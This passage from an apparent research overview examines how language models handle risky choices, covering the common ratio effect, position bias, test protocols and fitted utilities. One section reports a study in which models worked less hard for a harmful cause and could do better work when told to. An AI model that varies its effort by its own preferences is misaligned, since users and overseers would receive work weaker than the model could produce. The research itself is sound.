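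### Why larger models looked more human

Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, though the increase for larger models was not statistically significant. They tested twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 on six such questions, including those in the table above, and on ten questions about beliefs, such as how to judge a sample or combine evidence. On the preference questions, newer models were about 27 percentage points more likely than older ones to give the typical human answer. Larger models gave fewer answers that the researchers classed as rational than smaller models did.

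The belief questions showed the opposite trend. Newer models were about 41 percentage points more likely to answer rationally, and larger models also did better. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, whereas the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two.

The researchers conjecture that human feedback explains part of the trend in preferences. Developers had increasingly used people's ratings to train their models, and people may have rewarded answers that matched their own attitudes. Better performance on belief questions could come from more training data and computing power. The experiment tested neither explanation (the previous section covers the wider evidence on where such patterns come from). Ge and colleagues saw no systematic change in the Olmo 3 checkpoints after training on preferred and rejected answers. This is slight evidence against the conjecture about human feedback, though the preferences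 in that kind of training need not come from people.

These findings are compatible with those of Ge and colleagues. None of the twelve models was one of the later reasoning models, so the trend describes progress among models that mostly answered directly. In the newer study, larger open models also tended to resemble people more than smaller ones did, although they also followed expected value more closely. Training for reasoning then changed behavior more. Questions about beliefs usually have a correct answer that a model can calculate, while questions about preferences do not. Reasoning models appear to answer both by calculation, treating the option with the higher expected value as correct.

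The classification of answers as rational also affects the trend. In the problem with the two bonuses, Bini and colleagues count answers as rational only if the model makes the safe choice in both versions. A model that gambled both times would be just as consistent with expected utility theory, but they would class its answers as neither rational nor human-like. With only six preference questions, a few such classifications could matter.

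Telling the models to behave like a rational investor who uses expected utility increased rational answers to the preference questions by only about 4 percentage points. When the prompt also summarized Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the models to avoid the mistakes described, rational answers to the three questions based on prospect theory fell by about 29 points and human-like answers rose by about 20. The warning may have given the models a pattern to copy, as descriptions of loss-averse participants did in the experiments on mimicry.

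## Testing a machine against the axioms and against people

Ge and colleagues scored models by how closely their choices followed expected value, but a score of this kind doesn't measure irrationality. In the running example, it gives a better score to an agent that violates independence by picking A and D than to a cautious but consistent agent that picks A and C, because D has a higher expected value than C.

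*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) distinguishes two ways of assessing a decision-maker. One compares each choice with an answer key, and the other checks whether the choices together satisfy a stated standard. Using expected value as the answer key assumes that utility is linear in money. A consistency test needs no answer key, but it needs at least two related choices and a standard fixed in advance. Prospect theory can't serve as that standard, because a good fit to it would show that the decision-maker resembles people, not that it decides well.

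### What can distort the answers

A model's training data may include the problem. The amounts 3,000 and 4,000 appear throughout the literature on risky choice, usually next to the percentages of people who chose each option. An experimenter can test the model with both the original amounts and new ones. If A and D are the majority choices only with the original amounts, the model is probably recalling the published result. New amounts don't completely rule out recall, since a model could still recognise the structure of the problem.

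A model's choice can depend more on the order of the options than on their content. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* includes a check in which both options are the same investment, so a model with no position bias should choose each label half the time. Llama 3.1 8B came fairly close to an even split, but Gemma 4 31B and Claude 4.6 Sonnet gave nearly all the probability to one label. Position bias does little harm when one option is clearly better and has the most influence when the options are close in value. Experimenters have to use close options in common ratio problems, because otherwise no reversal can appear.

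Averaging over both orders reduces the bias from listing one option first. Suppose a model's preference for C over D is worth 1 unit in the logistic model of error, and being listed first is worth 3. The model then picks C 98% of the time when C comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. An experimenter who used only one order would report either a near-unanimous preference for C or a strong preference for D. The average, 55%, correctly favors C but understates the preference, since the model would pick C 73% of the time without the bias.

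A thousand answers to one prompt give a precise percentage for that prompt, but they don't show how the model would respond to other amounts or another wording. An experimenter who wants to generalise needs many problems. Bini and colleagues used six questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of them and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, a difference of one question.

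Comparing a model with a crowd creates a different problem, because a model that chooses A in 80% of its answers is inconsistent, while the 80% of people who choose A might each choose it every time. A fair comparison requires each person to answer the same questions several times, as in the Zurich experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues.

Testing one model instead of a crowd also removes an ambiguity. In a crowd with mixed tastes, random errors can flip the majority choice even if everyone's underlying utilities are consistent, so a flipped majority doesn't prove that individuals are inconsistent. This explanation doesn't apply to one model answering one prompt, but it could apply if the experimenter gives the model a different persona each time and pools the answers.

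### A protocol for the common ratio effect

The following design deals with most of these problems. The experimenter begins with fresh amounts that keep the options close in expected value:

- A: 1,730 for certain
- B: an 80% chance of 2,290, otherwise nothing
- C: a 10% chance of 1,730, otherwise nothing
- D: an 8% chance of 2,290, otherwise nothing

C and D offer the same prizes as A and B, but with both chances of winning divided by ten. The problem can be used to distinguish three models of choice because each predicts a different pair. An agent that maximises expected value picks B and D, the square-root agent picks A and C, and prospect theory with its 1992 median parameters predicts A and D.

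The experimenter puts each choice to the model 100 times in separate conversations, 50 times in each order, with the same temperature and the same instructions about whether to reason before answering. Refusals go in a separate column, because dropping them would hide a failure to compare the options. The strong test that Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend then asks whether A and C fall on the same side of one half. Some possible results are:

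| Share choosing A | Share choosing C | Verdict under the strong test |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 96% | Consistent and cautious |
| 3% | 2% | Consistent, and matches expected value |
| 98% | 60% | Does not reject expected utility |
| 98% | 45% | Too close to call with 100 answers |
| 98% | 20% | Rejects expected utility |

Noise alone can produce the drop from 98% to 60%. In the logistic model, an agent that picks A 98% of the time has a utility gap of 3.89 in units of its typical error. Dividing the chances by ten shrinks the gap to 0.389, and the agent then picks C 60% of the time. The weak test would count this drop as a violation. But this kind of noise can't change which option the agent picks more often, so it can't explain a fall to 20%.

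The 45% result is not enough to show that a model chooses C less than half the time. If the model's true rate were one half, 100 independent answers would often include 45 or fewer for C. A count of 39 or fewer would be significantly below half at the usual 5% level. If the true rate were 45%, the experimenter would need roughly 400 answers to show that it is below half.

Researchers also need to report results for each order separately. A model that picks C in 60% of all trials might pick it about 60% of the time in either order, or every time when C is listed first and 20% of the time when it is listed second. In the second case, the model is responding mainly to position, and its pooled answers are weak evidence about its attitude to risk.

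Because one set of amounts is only one problem, the experimenter should repeat the procedure with perhaps 30 sets, vary the wording, and count flips in both directions. A model with a human-like common ratio effect should flip from A to D much more often than from B to C. Even then, the test shows only that the choices don't fit a single utility function, not whether the model gives extra weight to certain outcomes, misjudges small probabilities or has learned the pattern from human answers.

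### Human-like answers from a different mechanism

The St Petersburg game shows how misleading one human-like answer can be. Its expected value is infinite, but people usually offer only a small sum to play. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 gave finite bids, with a median of $10. Judged by these bids alone, the models seem to share people's caution.

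The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which gives it an expected value of $21, a dollar for each toss and one more for the chance of 20 tails in a row. Of the 28 models, 26 bid in line with that value. The shortened game never pays more than the original and occasionally pays less, so it can't be worth more to anyone who prefers more money to less. But the published counts imply that at least 11 models offered $10 or less for the original and about $21 for the shortened game.

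The models' answers are inconsistent as well as unlike people's. The models probably report the expected value when it is finite and they can calculate it, and otherwise give a modest sum that sounds reasonable.

Other changes had similar effects. When Huang and colleagues gave the models $10,000 and 100 rounds to play, 13 of the 28 bid $100 a round, the most they could afford. When the prompt stated the player's wealth as either $100 or $10,000, 13 models bid nearly all of it. Only five followed what the researchers treat as the human pattern, raising their bids moderately with wealth.

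Huang and colleagues took the human patterns from earlier research instead of collecting new data, and they acknowledge that giving people the same prompts would be a stronger test. They also turned off the models' separate reasoning mode in most cases. They describe their results in terms of mechanisms, but they observed only the bids. They establish that the models' answers don't change from one version of the game to another the way people's answers are thought to.

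Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found a similar gap when models chose between a standard and a premium product. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine errand. The theory of human choice they tested predicts that buyers who think of a purchase as a treat are more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price. All 12 models chose the premium product more often with the treat wording, on average more than twice as often. The researchers could measure both sensitivities in ten of the models. Both changed in the predicted direction in only 26% of the combinations of model and wording, close to the 25% expected if each were equally likely to move either way, independently of the other.

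Each model was less likely to buy the premium product as its price rose and more likely to buy it as its quality rose, so the models were not choosing at random. But a retailer who used them to predict sales could correctly predict that the treat wording sells more premium jam and still misjudge how those buyers would react to a higher price. The researchers didn't test shoppers on the same products, so the comparison also depends on the theory being right about people.

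A good fit to prospect theory has the same weakness. Sun and colleagues point out that fitting such a model to choices does not independently test the mechanism. In the mimicry experiment, for example, Qwen 2.5 seemed to show ordinary human loss aversion but was apparently copying the majority described in its prompt. To get evidence about the process, an experimenter has to predict what will happen when something new changes, such as the format of the odds or the presence of risk, and then check the prediction.

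### Measuring coherence over many choices

Some researchers have tried to measure coherence directly instead of looking for particular human effects. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ² to every outcome. The fitted model predicts that outcome x beats outcome y with probability

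P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a standardised gap into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, for example, x wins 76% of the time.

These utilities described larger models better than smaller ones. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. The researchers also fitted a utility to each lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, and compared it with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The two grew closer as models became more capable, including when the model had to infer the odds itself, as with a future election.

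This is evidence of growing coherence, but it's a weak test of the independence axiom. A small average error over many lotteries can hide large errors in the few problems that produce the common ratio effect. Expected utility theory and prospect theory also agree on most random pairs of gambles, as the choices13k data showed. Mazeika and colleagues derive the size of each utility from how reliably a model chooses one outcome over another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived it from choices between lotteries, so the two scales may differ even for an agent that satisfies every axiom.

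*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses a more direct source of data, the scores a model gives every possible token before it picks one. If the model must answer "A" or "B", the gap between their scores determines the odds of each answer through the logistic model of error, with temperature as the size of the error. A gap of 3.89 in favor of "A" at temperature 1 means that the model answers "A" 98% of the time. For open models, a researcher can therefore calculate these odds from one pass instead of estimating them from a hundred samples. In a common ratio test, expected utility requires the gap to keep its sign after the researcher corrects for the order of the options.

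The method measures what a model would answer immediately, so it can't show what a reasoning model would choose after working through the problem. The published experiment also described investments by their average return and standard deviation and never mixed each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, so it didn't test the independence axiom.

Helzner proposes a single number, α, to measure how closely an agent's choices follow subjective expected utility, which uses the agent's own probabilities and utilities. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(α × the option's expected utility). At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it picks the best option more reliably. A cautious agent can score as highly as a risk-neutral one, because the method estimates the agent's utilities instead of assuming they equal money.

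For bets on urns, GPT-4o's α fell from about 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. If two options differ in expected utility by 5% of the range between the best and worst outcomes, GPT-4o would choose the better one 99.6% of the time at temperature 0 and 93% of the time at temperature 1.5. Some decline is unsurprising, since a higher temperature makes any answer more random. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no clear trend, but in the one task where Helzner calculated the experiment's sensitivity, the experiment could not have reliably detected even a decline as large as GPT-4o's.

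A high α doesn't guarantee that the agent obeys Savage's axioms either. An agent that avoids unknown odds can look like a reliable maximiser with pessimistic beliefs, because the method estimates both α and the agent's beliefs from the same choices. Helzner therefore uses α only to compare conditions within one experiment, not to rank GPT-4o and Claude by rationality.

### Coherent choices that don't affect effort

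A model can rank outcomes consistently without acting to bring about the ones it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The utilities predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

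Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Widening the gap in utility between the outcomes didn't change this, and neither did letting the models reason before writing an essay. But the models could do better work. When Zhou and Ackerman added an instruction to make a strong effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

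An agent that wanted the high-ranked outcome, and believed that better work made it more likely, should have made the effort. The models may not have believed that the competition was real, but the stakes had some effect. Work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. Among the outcomes the models ranked, however, a higher position brought no extra effort. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations, so the gap between preferences and behaviour may depend on the task.

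A test of stated choices therefore can't establish how a model will behave as an agent. A developer who needs to know whether a trading or purchasing agent is consistent should test the actions it takes in that job.

### When to aim for the human pattern

A model meant to predict or simulate people should match the human pattern. If it stands in for survey respondents, it should choose A and D as often as they do and reproduce their disagreements and inconsistencies along with the majority answer. A model that maximised expected value instead would simulate them badly, even if its choices were rational.

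Giving a model someone's demographic details is not enough to make it reproduce that person's risk preferences. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) used lottery choices by 1,307 people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. They told GPT-4o and o1-mini each respondent's city, age, gender, education and income, then asked the models to answer as that person. Both models were more risk averse than the people they imitated, though o1-mini came closer. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, prompts in Chinese produced worse matches than prompts in English, even though Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language.

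The instructions may have made the models more cautious, because they said to compare the expected income carefully with the potential risks. But a more neutral request to imitate people also has limited effects. When Huang and colleagues added "Imagine you are a human" to their St Petersburg prompts, human-like response patterns rose only from 13 to 27 out of 112. The evidence is stronger for training on people's actual answers, as with Centaur.

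A machine that advises people should not simply copy what most people choose. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with paired bets, an assistant that copied the majority would have left its client $10 worse off than the two rejected bets would have, whatever the outcome. It also shouldn't maximise expected value by default, since a client may have good reasons to prefer a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. The assistant should follow the client's own attitude to risk and apply it consistently, regardless of how the options are worded.

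The twelve models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* differed almost fourfold in their aversion to risk, so a client who gave no instructions could get different portfolios from different companies' models. Fine-tuning can replace a model's default level of risk aversion. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to be almost risk neutral, with a target penalty of 0.0001 per unit of risk, its choices on new problems implied a penalty of 0.000087. The training also nearly removed its tendency to favor one identical option over another.

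Finding out the client's attitude is harder. People's answers depend on the wording and on whether they are asked to choose or to state a price, so an assistant that infers a risk penalty from a few choices may mistake an effect of the questionnaire for the client's preference. The assistant can ask the same question in several ways and show the client any conflicting answers. A client who still wants A and D after seeing how the two choices are related may care about certainty itself. If so, an assistant that substituted C for D without telling the client would be overruling a preference rather than correcting a mistake.
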